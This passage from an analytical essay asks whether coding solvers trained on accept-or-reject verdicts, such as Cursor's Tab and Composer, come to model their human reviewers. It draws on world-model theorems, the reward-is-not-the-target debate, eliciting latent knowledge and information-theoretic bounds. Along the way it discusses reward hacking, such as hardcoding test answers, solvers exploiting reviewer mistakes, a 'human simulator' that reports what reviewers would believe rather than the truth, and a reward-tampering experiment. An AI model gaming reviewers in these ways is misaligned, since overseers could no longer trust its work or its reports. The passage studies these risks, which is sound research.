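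The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines its reward. A solver that submits suggestions to reviewers breaks this assumption, because a suggestion wins acceptance partly by changing what the reviewer believes. We could treat the reviewer's whole reaction as part of the reward function and leave in the environment only facts such as how hurried the reviewer is. But the proof takes the reward function as known and recovers only the causes that feed into it. It could then show that a robust solver had learned how common hurried reviewers are, but not that it had learned how any reviewer thinks. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the theorem to decisions that affect the environment, because they made this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

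### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers agents that act over many steps. Here a world model is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence. Its failure rate δ measures how far its chance of achieving a goal falls below that of the best possible agent. If the true probability of some transition is P, an observer who can see the agent's choices can estimate P with an error of at most

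√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a 50% chance and an agent that performs as well as the best possible one, the error is at most 10 percentage points if the agent can handle sequences of 51 subgoals. With two subgoals the limit is 71 points, so the observer learns almost nothing from it. With one subgoal the denominator is zero, so the formula gives no limit.

The agent's implied model can also be inaccurate about rare events. With 51 subgoals, it could assign a probability of almost 3% to an event that happens 1% of the time. A solver could therefore meet the theorem's standard and still model a reviewer's unusual reactions poorly.

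Tab fits the theorem's assumptions badly.

| What the theorem assumes | How Tab compares |
|---|---|
| The agent sees the whole state of its environment | Tab sees the code, but not what the programmer is thinking |
| The chance of each transition stays the same | Programmers change their habits, and Tab's own updates may change what they accept |
| The agent can pursue many goals on request | Tab pursues one goal, acceptance |
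| Some goals take several steps | Tab makes a suggestion and gets a response, though Cursor's real reward also takes account of suggestions that may follow |

The fourth row matters most. Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about "myopic" agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their next action. An optimal myopic agent's choices may provide no information about the transition probabilities, because one can be constructed that is optimal whatever those probabilities are. They conclude that only agents with multi-step goals need a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their environment, which would address the first row but not the shortness of Tab's goals.

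The 2025 team trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions, but the team could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from agents that did well on average at long sequences. So the conclusion can be roughly right even for agents that don't fully meet the conditions. That might matter for Cursor's Composer, which works over many steps. But most of those steps involve files and commands, so a good model of its environment could be mostly a model of software.

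Tab's choices reveal slightly more than a myopic agent's have to, because silence always earns exactly 0. If the best possible policy shows a suggestion, an observer can infer that the suggestion's chance of acceptance is above 25%. Suppose Cursor varied the threshold and told Tab, with each request, to show only suggestions with at least a 10% chance of acceptance, or 20%, and so on up to 90%. To get all nine decisions right, a policy would have to estimate that chance to within about ten points. The theorem's proof extracts probabilities in much the same way, from a series of either-or choices.

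A coding tool with a setting for how eagerly it makes suggestions would come close to this. The setting would give a solver more reason to form an acceptance predictor than a single fixed threshold does, but still no reason to represent why reviewers accept.

### What a reward strengthens

The theorems establish what a system's behaviour must encode if it performs well enough under certain conditions, but not what training actually produces. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argues that a system trained to earn reward won't necessarily come to want reward, because the reward's direct effect is to strengthen whatever computations led to it. If someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, the robot's computations at that moment are probably about recognising and gripping trash, so the reward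 strengthens those and doesn't automatically produce computations about the button.

Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without a model of the environment. Cursor trains Tab this way. When a programmer accepts a suggested closing bracket, the reward strengthens whatever computation led Tab to suggest it, probably one that tracks unclosed brackets. Tab could receive millions of these rewards without ever having a computation about programmers for them to strengthen.

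Training still selects for reward, since versions that earn more of it survive, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward for reaching a goal and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue reproductive success as such. For Tab, if programmers accept code that runs and matches the surrounding style, selecting for acceptance is the same as selecting for those two properties.

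This reply is weaker when the things that usually accompany acceptance don't lead to it, as in the example of plain and polished styles. Even there, a fixed habit gets as much reward as a model of the reviewer would. Training would favour representing reviewers only if no fixed habit did as well, for instance because knowing the reviewer brought a large gain. How far Turner's argument applies to narrow solvers depends on how common that situation is.

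Turner is also writing about what a system values, while the question here is what a narrow solver represents. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. An agent can fit this definition without explicitly representing reward. A solver might model its reviewers in detail to write explanations they can follow, and still prefer correct code they reject to bad code they accept. Another solver might pursue acceptance through habits alone.

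Turner's follow-up, *2025-era “reward hacking” does not show that reward is the optimization target*, distinguishes pursuing reward itself from finding unintended ways to earn it, such as writing the expected test answers into the code. He says advanced models often find such ways, and that he never meant to deny it. The polished style is another unintended way to earn reward, so his argument leaves room for a solver that exploits its reviewers' mistakes. As evidence that models seldom pursue reward itself, he cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude gradually into changing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He concedes that this tests only tampering, and that nobody can reliably tell why a system chose an action, because different motives can produce the same behaviour.

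Others think Turner's original claim covers too few systems to matter much. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of training methods. Turner has also dropped one of his own arguments. In 2022 he thought that a system in early training wouldn't know about reward, so there would be no thoughts about reward to strengthen. He now accepts that language models already understand reward before they are trained on it. By the same reasoning, a solver built from a language model may already know something about reviewers.

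### Truth or what a reviewer would believe

Turner's argument is about which computations are active when a reward arrives. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask which of two computations training would produce if both could give the right answers. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what the cameras will show after any series of actions. The developers train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The training cases are simple enough for people to be confident of the answer.

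Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator infers what a person would believe after watching the video that the predictor forecasts. The two give the same answers on every training case that people judge correctly. If a thief later replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

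Narrow solvers face a similar choice when they make claims about their own work, such as that a code change fixes a bug. A solver could make the claim when the change does fix the bug, or when a reviewer would think so. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the people who provide the training answers ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake. They mostly set this problem aside to ask which reporter training would favour if people made no mistakes. It can't be set aside for acceptance training, because reviewers often accept faulty work.

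When both reporters fit the data equally well, training may favour the simpler one, and which is simpler may depend on the predictor. The direct translator seems simpler at first because it only needs to match each human concept to something in the predictor, while the human simulator needs a complete account of how people understand the world. But the human simulator stays the same size however complicated the predictor becomes. If the predictor represents a room atom by atom, the translation needed to report how many people are in it could be longer than a simulation of a person.

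Developers could instead penalise reporters that take a long time to answer. The human simulator has to simulate a person's reasoning even for a simple question, whereas the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues think this is more promising. The penalty could still fail if the human reasoning needed for the training questions is fairly easy and the predictor is so large that searching it takes longer than simulating that reasoning. Christiano and colleagues look for any conceivable case in which a training method fails, so these examples show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely that is.

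For many narrow solvers, a direct translator seems to be smaller than a simulator of the reviewer. A coding system's internal idea of a function returning the right value is probably close to a programmer's, so there is little to translate. Simulating a reviewer's beliefs would require a good deal of knowledge about people that is no use for writing code. A system that discovers new materials might represent them in ways that no human would recognise, which would make translation harder, but simulating a reviewer would still require it to acquire a model of human reasoning.

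Reviewers' mistakes favour a solver that departs from the truth, but not necessarily one that simulates people. Suppose reviewers answer 1,000 questions about a solver's code and get 30 wrong, 24 of them because they call the tests adequate without opening the test files. A completely truthful solver would disagree with the reviewers 30 times, and a human simulator would never disagree. A solver that always called the tests adequate but was truthful about everything else would disagree only six times, and that habit would probably be much easier to learn than a simulation of the reviewers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* suggests that a human simulator probably contains a description of how people reason, which investigators could try to detect. A solver that had only learned to call the tests adequate would give them much less to detect.

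The remaining six mistakes would reward a solver for learning more about its reviewers. Whether it could do so depends on how regular those mistakes are and how much it could infer about their causes from a record of acceptances and rejections.

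## Is an accept-or-reject signal too sparse to teach a rich model of people?

Acceptance training can teach a solver a model of its reviewers only if the acceptance signals contain enough information about them, however useful that model would be. One objection to the argument that this training teaches human models is that the signals contain almost no such information.

A reviewer who accepts or rejects a patch (a proposed change to a program) gives one of two verdicts and no reasons. The verdicts are noisy, because reviewers get tired, get distracted and contradict themselves. In technical work, most verdicts depend on whether the output is correct, not on who checked it. Each verdict also covers a whole output, so the solver can't tell which part of its work earned it. *Bits per sample*, an essay on the efficiency of this kind of training, points out that a language model may write tens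 of thousands of tokens (word fragments) before it receives a single reward. Since verdicts mostly reflect correctness and chance, they contain little information about the reviewer. A single written comment, such as "I skip the test files when I'm busy", would reveal more about the reviewer than hundreds of verdicts.

### The most that n judgements can teach

Information theory makes this reply precise. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers can identify one object in a set of 2^20, or 1,048,576, but not in a larger set.

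Suppose developers train a solver on n accept-or-reject verdicts, and the tasks and starting weights (the network's internal numbers before acceptance training) hold no information about the reviewers. If everything except the verdicts is fixed, including the random choices made during training, the finished solver depends only on the sequence of verdicts. There are 2^n possible sequences, so training can produce at most 2^n different solvers. If there were more than 2^n kinds of reviewer, at least two kinds would produce the same solver, and nothing inside it could distinguish them. The finished solver therefore holds at most n bits of information about its reviewers.

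The limit is lower when verdicts are predictable. If reviewers accept a quarter of outputs, a verdict carries on average at most

−0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.81 bits

and a reviewer who accepts everything supplies no information at all.

Only part of those 0.81 bits can be about the reviewer. That part equals the uncertainty about the verdict for someone who knows only the work, minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the reviewer. The table shows this difference for three kinds of patch, for a solver that initially assigns equal probability to two types of reviewer.

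| Patch | Uncertainty, knowing the work | Uncertainty, knowing the reviewer too | Information about the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer would reject it, because it crashes | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Any reviewer would decide by tossing a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One type accepts it 80% of the time, the other 20% | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

A verdict reveals less about the reviewer when it depends on whether the work is correct, because it can then be predicted from the work alone. A noisy verdict also reveals less, because even someone who knows the reviewer well can't predict it.

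The limit applies only to what the verdicts add, so a solver can hold far more than n bits about people if the information comes from other sources. Tab doesn't meet the condition about tasks, because each of its tasks is a programmer's own code, which reflects that programmer's habits. Solvers built from language models don't meet the condition about starting weights, because they have already learned from human writing. The limit also assumes that each verdict is only a yes or no. A reviewer who marks each of 30 steps separately supplies up to 30 bits, which is one reason process feedback could teach a solver more about people than results feedback. A written comment can carry even more information.

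### What Tab could receive in a day

If users accepted 25% of suggestions and every one of Tab's 400 million daily requests led to a suggestion, the responses would carry at most 0.81 bits each, or about 324 million bits (40 megabytes) a day. The true figure must be lower, because Tab often shows nothing. If one request in ten led to a suggestion, the limit would be about 32 million bits a day. Jain's team gives neither the accept rate nor the share of requests that lead to a suggestion.

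Even that is a lot of information, so the total doesn't support the sparsity reply, which is stronger for individuals. A programmer who responds to 200 suggestions in a day supplies at most 162 bits, and most of those concern the code. Evidence of a trait that nearly all programmers share, such as a dislike of long suggestions in the middle of a line, accumulates across everyone's responses, while evidence of a trait specific to one programmer comes only from that programmer's responses. Training on a large product's data could therefore teach a model a great deal about reviewers in general but little about any one of them.

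### The cost of learning one trait

Learning a simple trait takes few judgements. Suppose there are two equally common types of reviewer, one that likes thorough comments in code and one that dislikes them. On a patch where comments matter, each type follows its taste 80% of the time. Comments matter in only one patch in ten, and both types give the same verdicts on the rest.

Start with even odds between the types. A verdict that fits the comment-liking type multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and one that fits the other type divides them by 4. If the reviewer does like comments, four verdicts in five point the right way, so each telling verdict moves the odds by an average of 0.6 steps, or a factor of about 2.3. Confidence of 99% requires odds of 99 to 1. The average evidence reaches that level after 5.5 telling verdicts, so about six verdicts, or 55 to 60 patches, identify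 the type. (The odds actually move in whole steps of 4, and a lead of three verdicts gives only 64 to 1. Someone who waited for a lead of four would need about 66 patches on average, and sometimes many more.)

In the table's terms, each informative verdict carries at most 0.28 bits about the reviewer's type, or 0.028 bits per patch on average. That is about 3% of the one-bit limit, but it is enough because the type itself is only one bit. A solver with 50 reviewers would need to store only 50 bits to know each one's type.

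Learning a reviewer's psychology takes far more verdicts than learning a single preference. Suppose a reviewer's taste depends on ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether a deadline is near or whether this part of the program has caused trouble before. If the solver had to learn a separate preference for each of the 1,024 possible combinations, and each preference took six informative verdicts, it would need over 6,000 of them. With about one verdict in ten being informative, that means about 61,000 patches. A reviewer who judged 20 patches a day, 250 days a year, would need twelve years to get through them.

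The solver could learn faster than this, because people are more regular than a table of 1,024 unrelated entries. If each circumstance only made the reviewer a little stricter or more lenient, the solver would have ten quantities to learn. A thousand reviewers could also review the 61,000 patches in about three days, if they all reacted to the same circumstances in the same way. But the solver would need to know the circumstances, and a record of accepted and rejected patches doesn't include whether a deadline was near.

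These sums also assume an ideal learner that knows from the start that there are two types, how each behaves and which patches involve taste. A model entering acceptance training has none of this knowledge unless its initial weights supply it. Acceptance training also collects evidence inefficiently. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, illustrates this with the task of memorising a random number between 1 and N. If N is 1,000, showing the system the number supplies about 10 bits. Telling it only whether its first guess was right supplies about 0.01 bits, because the verdict is almost certain to be "wrong". The results of the post's 60 training runs fit the prediction that learning from such verdicts takes far more attempts.

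A solver's outputs are, in effect, guesses about what reviewers accept, and training pushes it towards outputs that already do well. Once it comments thoroughly on every patch, it no longer gets verdicts on sparsely commented ones. It could then receive verdicts for months without learning which reviewers would have preferred fewer comments.

### Whether correctness settles most verdicts

The sparsity reply assumes that correctness explains most verdicts in technical work, which is true of formal proofs but less so of code review. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which automated tests grade the solutions. Four maintainers from three of the projects in the set reviewed 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to add them to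 the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that they would have turned down about half of the patches that passed the tests.

If a patch that passes its tests has an even chance of acceptance, the maintainers' decision adds nearly one bit of information beyond the test result. Some of that information concerns correctness, because tests miss faults. The maintainers could reject a patch for failing at its main job, breaking other code or having poor code quality, and mainly the last reason leaves room for taste.

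Some of the accept-or-reject signal is noise. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, rejecting about 15. Chance could explain the rejections, but so could a difference in standards between these maintainers and whoever first accepted the patches, and METR's figure doesn't separate the two. A solver can't separate them either unless it has some clue to who is judging, and without one it can't learn anything about individual reviewers from their disagreements.

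### How much training gets out of a verdict

The limit is the most that verdicts can teach, and a model may learn much less from them in real training. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the family of methods that includes acceptance training, on math problems whose answers a program can check.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that training on an accept-or-reject signal provides about one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is, while learning from worked examples provides information with every token. When attempts are thousands of tokens long, the accept-or-reject signal provides roughly a thousand times less information per token than worked examples do. The company trained models on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which provided at most 320,000 bits. It estimates that the whole training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero,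 a reasoning model, provided 5.3 million bits.

If training adds so little information, a small change to the model should be able to hold it. The company tested this with LoRA, which keeps a model's existing weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. In RL on mathematics, the smallest standard version of LoRA did as well as training the entire model. This fits the company's estimate but doesn't confirm it, because the result would have been the same if training had absorbed a hundred times more information than the company estimated. The smallest version still had 3 million trainable numbers. At 16 bits each, they could hold 48 million bits, 150 times what the verdicts could supply.

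Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, ran a much tighter test, with only 13 trainable numbers, which take up 208 bits. Training ran three times through 7,500 school-level word problems with four attempts at each, so the rewards could carry at most 90,000 bits. The model's score rose from 76% to 91%, and with 120 trainable numbers it reached 95%. Training the 13 numbers on worked solutions instead raised the score to only 83%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper also cites another team's score of 88.2% for the untrained model. On six mathematics tests, most of them harder, training 196 numbers still gave 87% of the average improvement from training all 7.6 billion.

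Less than 0.25% of the maximum information was therefore enough for most of the gain on the word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, such as by writing longer answers. They note that the Qwen models they used may already have been trained on similar problems. Llama models, from a different company, generally needed about ten times as many trainable numbers to do equally well.

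The 208 bits also strictly limit anything else the training could have added. If developers trained a solver on acceptance by adjusting only 13 such numbers, those numbers could store the types of at most 208 reviewers in the example above, which would leave no room for improving the code. They could not hold a new theory of how programmers think, though they might be enough to bring out one that was already in the model.

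*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, tries to explain why so little information achieves so much. Learning to predict text supplies far more bits than a reward does, but most of them concern details that don't affect whether the model succeeds at a particular task, while all of a reward's bits concern success. The essay argues that RL can therefore make small, precise changes to a strong model, sometimes with clear gains after only ten rounds of training, but can't supply the many bits needed for something like learning a language from scratch. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 had room to store about three bits for every token of its training text. That is roughly 3,000 bits for a 1,000-token document, compared with one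 bit for a verdict on a patch of the same length.

The essay assumes, in a footnote, that the reward measures exactly what the developers want. Acceptance doesn't, so the signal can be "on target" for reviewers' tastes as well as for working code. If reviewers prefer thorough comments, the few bits in their verdicts push towards thorough comments as precisely as they push towards working code. Sparse signals don't prevent shaped outputs, the lowest level of human modelling, because a language model needs to change little to satisfy a taste for comments or a polished style.

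An accept-or-reject signal can also show which choices in a long output mattered, given enough attempts. The update rule gives every choice in an accepted patch the same push, including those that had no influence on the verdict. But Morris and colleagues point out that, over many fresh attempts, whatever affects the reward keeps coming up with it, while everything else cancels out. Suppose a feature that appears in half of all patches raises the chance of acceptance from 50% to 60%. About 400 verdicts would distinguish this difference from chance. If the solver had to find the feature among a thousand candidates, it would need stronger evidence to avoid being misled by coincidences, but about 1,600 verdicts would be enough. The number of verdicts needed rises much faster as effects get smaller, because detecting half the difference takes four times as many, and most effects of an individual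 reviewer's personality on a verdict are probably small.

These experiments probably overstate how much a model can learn from each person's decision to accept or reject. A program checked the answers, and programs don't tire as people do. The mathematics models also made between 4 and 32 attempts at each problem, so training could compare good and bad attempts directly. RLinf notes that in live code completion each request usually produces one suggestion and one response, which rules out methods that rely on such comparisons and makes the training updates noisier.

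### Predicting acceptance from Copilot's records

The most direct evidence on what acceptance signals contain comes from people using GitHub's Copilot. For *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) collected two weeks of records from 535 consenting Microsoft programmers working in Python. Copilot made 168,807 suggestions, about 316 per person, and the programmers accepted about a fifth. At that rate, each response carries at most about 0.72 bits, so the average programmer supplied no more than about 230 bits in two weeks, enough to store about 29 characters of plain text.

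Copilot recorded a rejection whenever the programmer kept typing, whether or not they had looked at the suggestion. The appendix to the earlier version, *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), describes two groups of suggestions that were especially likely to be rejected. One was single characters such as a bracket, which the researchers think were too small to notice. The other was endings for half-typed words, which may have distracted people who were already typing them. In both cases the rejections probably depend on human attention, but a solver could learn from the text alone to avoid such suggestions.

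The researchers trained a model to predict each response from the code, the suggestion, Copilot's confidence and the programmer's recent behaviour. It was right 81.1% of the time, but always predicting a rejection would have been right 78.9%, so on this measure the records helped very little. A fairer test is to take one accepted and one rejected suggestion at random and measure how often the model scores the accepted one higher. It did so in 78.0% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 69% after training on only 1,688 examples, 1% of the data. Copilot's confidence and the length of the suggestion alone were enough for 71%.

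Mozannar and colleagues then gave the model each programmer's identity and trained it on other sessions by the same people. The share of pairs it ranked correctly rose from 78.0% to 79.5%. When they instead removed all information about the suggestion, the share fell to 63.1%. Information about Copilot's suggestion therefore helped the model's ranking far more than the programmer's identity did, as the sparsity reply predicts.

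But the 1.5-point rise underestimates how much the person matters. The original model's input already included whether the programmer had accepted recent suggestions, which roughly indicated how lenient each programmer was. Adding names could help only with what those recent responses missed, and each programmer had supplied only a few hundred responses. The rise also doesn't measure how much knowing the reviewer would improve the suggestions, because it includes differences in strictness that wouldn't change which suggestion is best.

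Another experiment by the same team tested whether acceptance is easier to predict with information about what programmers were doing at the time, which the records don't contain. In an earlier study, 21 programmers had watched recordings of their own work and labelled what they were doing at each moment, choosing from twelve states such as checking a suggestion or thinking about their code. Without these states, a model predicted acceptance with 61.9% accuracy for programmers outside its training data. With them, accuracy rose to 83.6%. The programmers labelled their states afterwards, when they could see what they had done, so some labels may partly give away the decision. Even so, the result suggests that some of the apparent noise in acceptance signals comes from what the person was doing at the time.

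That supports both sides of the argument. A solver would get many more suggestions accepted if it could tell whether a programmer was checking its suggestion or thinking about something else, so there is a reason to model more than people's fixed tastes. But Copilot's records hold only timings, code and responses, and an acceptance signal can't teach a solver to recognise a state that doesn't affect any of its inputs. A tool with access to the programmer's screen or messages wouldn't have the same limitation.

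The records do contain enough to reproduce the bias towards short suggestions that GitHub later reported. Mozannar and colleagues trained another model on only the code and the suggestions, and used it to score correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut off at every possible length. When the code already included part of the solution, the model gave its highest score to a fragment from the first fifth of the solution in over 60 problems, and to a single token in at least 40. The researchers attribute this to the first line of a solution being more likely to be right than the whole. They caution that Copilot may simply have shown mostly short suggestions during the study. If the bias is real, the model learned something about how reviewers respond without any data on the reviewers themselves.

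### Bits about what people want

In a 2019 reply to Kumar and Garrabrant, Rohin Shah also counted bits, but he asked how many a useful system needs. He imagined all the ways a system could behave, with each bit of information about what people want ruling out half of them. A general rule such as "prefer plans with small side effects" supplies only a few bits. He argued that the most useful systems would obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly. A system that knew what people want that precisely would have a model of them, even if only an implicit one. He concluded that avoiding human models would greatly reduce performance, and illustrated the gap by comparing Siri with Samantha, the far more capable assistant in the film *Her*.

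Together, Shah's argument and the sparsity reply suggest that whatever teaches a coding system to program may also teach it about people. Suppose that writing a certain function involves 50 choices, each with four equally plausible options. Getting them all right takes 100 bits. A verdict carries at most one bit, so a system that learned only from verdicts would need at least 100 of them for that one function, and in practice far more. Coding systems instead get most of the bits from the request, the surrounding code and their earlier training, and the verdicts only adjust the result. If verdicts are too sparse to teach a system about people, they are also too sparse to teach it to program.

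How far this applies depends on the task. Shah made a possible exception for tools with formal specifications, which would include theorem provers, though he expected a limit to how useful such tools could be. But when a user asks a coding agent only to "make this page load faster", the agent has to use some idea of what users usually want to judge whether this one would accept blurrier images or a new dependency on outside software.

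Shah's argument shows only that a system needs to know what users want, for example that most dislike blurry images. A system could have many bits of that information and few about how users check its work, for example that most test a page only on a fast connection. But the two kinds of information tend to come from the same sources, and developers who train a solver on human-written text to supply the first have no easy way to leave out the second.

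## What changes when the solver has already learned from human text and code?

The limit of n bits from n verdicts holds only if the solver's starting weights contain no information about people. Some narrow solvers nearly meet this condition. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from random weights and the rules of each game. AlphaFold learned mainly from laboratory-measured protein shapes and the sequences of related proteins. Neither system learned from human prose. If DeepMind had also rewarded AlphaZero for chess moves that spectators enjoyed, those verdicts would have been almost its only source of information about people, and a thousand of them could have taught it at most a thousand bits.

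Developers usually make coding solvers by training a general language model further. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent built from Kimi K2.5, an open general model from Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor trained it on more data, mostly code, and then used RL on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, succinct and in line with good engineering practice, with extra rewards for coding style and communication. Cursor also trains Composer on real users' responses. In a live test of an earlier version, Jackson and colleagues found that with this training, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

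Composer is a narrow solver because of the job Cursor gives it, not because of what it knows. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), after users discovered that Composer 2 came from Kimi, a Cursor vice president said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model. But computing power is a poor guide to where a model's knowledge of people came from, because RL uses so much of it for each bit of information. The extra code it trained on probably taught Composer something about people too, since programmers write names and comments for other programmers to read.

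Cursor describes its next model as trained from scratch rather than built on an open model. According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model*, the company also wants it to work beyond coding. "From scratch" presumably means that Cursor does its own pretraining on human text and code, so the model would still start acceptance training knowing far more about people than AlphaZero did.

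### Selecting a description instead of building one

Suppose a solver has to work out which of 1,024 equally likely kinds of reviewer is judging its code. If pretraining has already given it a description of each kind, it needs 10 bits of information to pick the right one. If it has to build a 10,000-bit description itself (about 1,250 characters of plain text), it needs all 10,000 bits. In the earlier example of reviewers who like or dislike comments, each patch supplied an average of 0.028 bits about the reviewer. At that rate, picking a description takes at least about 360 patches, while building one takes at least about 360,000.

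Selection can give the solver only the closest description of the reviewer that it already has. If the reviewer is unlike anyone in its pretraining data, the solver would still have to learn that reviewer's habits slowly.

Pretraining also weakens the earlier argument that a solver would have to learn too much about people to simulate a reviewer. A language model already has much of that knowledge, so training only has to connect it to the solver's choices, which may be a much smaller change.

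*The persona selection model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, describes selection more formally. To predict text, a model has to represent the many kinds of people who write it or appear in it. The post calls these representations personas, and treats pretraining as producing a probability for each one. Later training then works like evidence. If a is a persona and the developers train the model to give output y to input x,

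P(a | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, a) · P(a)

so personas that would probably have given that output become more likely, and the others become less likely.

A representation that starts out unlikely doesn't take much more evidence to select. In the comments example, about six telling verdicts raised even odds to 99 to 1. Reaching the same odds from 1 to 999 would take about 14. A reader commenting on *The persona selection model* recommends counting evidence this way, but adds that developers usually train so that each new example gets more weight than a pretraining document, so the change can be faster than the formula implies.

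The post is about the character a language model plays when it answers, whereas a reviewer model represents the person who will judge the answer. Predicting text also gives a language model practice at representing other people, because continuing a forum thread means predicting how several people will respond to each other. But evidence that training selects a character for the model to play is only indirect evidence that it selects a model of the reviewer.

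### What a chat model knows about its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked directly for a model of the reader in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model. Two language models wrote 13,900 conversations in which the user played someone of a particular age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate a trait from the chat model's internal activity. On conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for status.

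These probes read the model's state after the researchers added a message beginning "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait. That message may have prompted the model to work out the answer. A separate set of probes read the model's state at the end of the user's last message, with no added message, and was right 91% to 96% of the time. The model therefore held the information while preparing to answer an ordinary request.

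To test whether the model used this information, the researchers shifted its internal state in the direction that a probe associated with a trait, then asked it 30 questions per trait. GPT-4 matched the altered answers to the right trait for 93% to 100% of the questions. In one case, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but it claimed there were no direct flights after the researchers shifted its internal state toward low user status.

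On the four-level scale, an internal representation of the user that changes the output is a reviewer model if the user also judges the answers. But these users were invented, and the instructions for writing the conversations asked for the trait to show. A programmer who asks for a bug fix reveals less about themselves. The traits were also broad social categories, which are unlikely to indicate whether a reviewer opens the test files. Chen and colleagues studied only the chat version of the model, so their results can't separate what it learned in pretraining from what later training added.

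### How little training can bring out an ability

Experiments in mathematics provide the best evidence that a small signal can bring out an ability a model already has. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small mathematics model repeatedly on one problem, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. Its score on a standard test of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

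Training on nearly every problem the team tried raised the score by about 30 points or more, and a problem from one branch of mathematics improved results in the others. One problem asked for a wind speed, which required the cube root of 2,048. That is about 12.7, but the answer key said 12.8. Before training, the model had answered 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%, so its most common answer was marked wrong even though it was more accurate. Training on this problem still improved the model's results on other problems. Because so many different problems, including one with a faulty answer, led to similar gains, most of the gain probably comes from what the model knew before.

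Training on one example can still provide much more than one bit of feedback, however. The model made 1,024 attempts at the problem in each training step and took fewer than 100 steps to start solving it almost every time, so it received around 100,000 verdicts before then. After that, the verdicts were nearly all the same and carried very little information, yet the test scores kept rising. Wang and colleagues also raised the score by about 27 points with no reward for correct answers, using only a term that encourages more varied outputs. They attribute part of the improvement in some runs to the model learning to present its answer in the right format.

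*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) later reported that training on a single, carefully chosen mathematics problem also improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) investigated where in an answer such gains arise. They compared a pretrained base model with a version further trained by RL on mathematics. On 120 competition problems, the base model solved 10.0% on average and the trained one 19.3%. The trained model nearly always began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word raised its score to 13.2%, recovering 35% of the gain. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different words. These switches occurred at only about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

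The 4% figure understates the change. Answers written this way averaged 6,217 tokens, so about 250 tokens in each answer came from the trained model, which chose each one based on all the preceding text. The result for "Alright" is stronger evidence of selection, because one fixed word contains no information about the problem.

Cursor found that Composer 2's success rate improved throughout RL training, both on its first attempt and when it was allowed many attempts. If RL only brought out abilities the base model already had, the success rate over many attempts would have improved little, because the base model could already find the same solutions by trying repeatedly. Cursor concludes that the training extended the range of problems the model could solve. Intensive RL may therefore build new abilities as well as bring out existing ones, and that could include new knowledge about users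 if their responses supplied enough information.

All these experiments rewarded correct or good work, and the ability they brought out was reasoning or programming. None of the teams tested whether a few verdicts could bring out knowledge of a reader in the same way, so that idea is an inference from their results.

### Narrow training with broad effects

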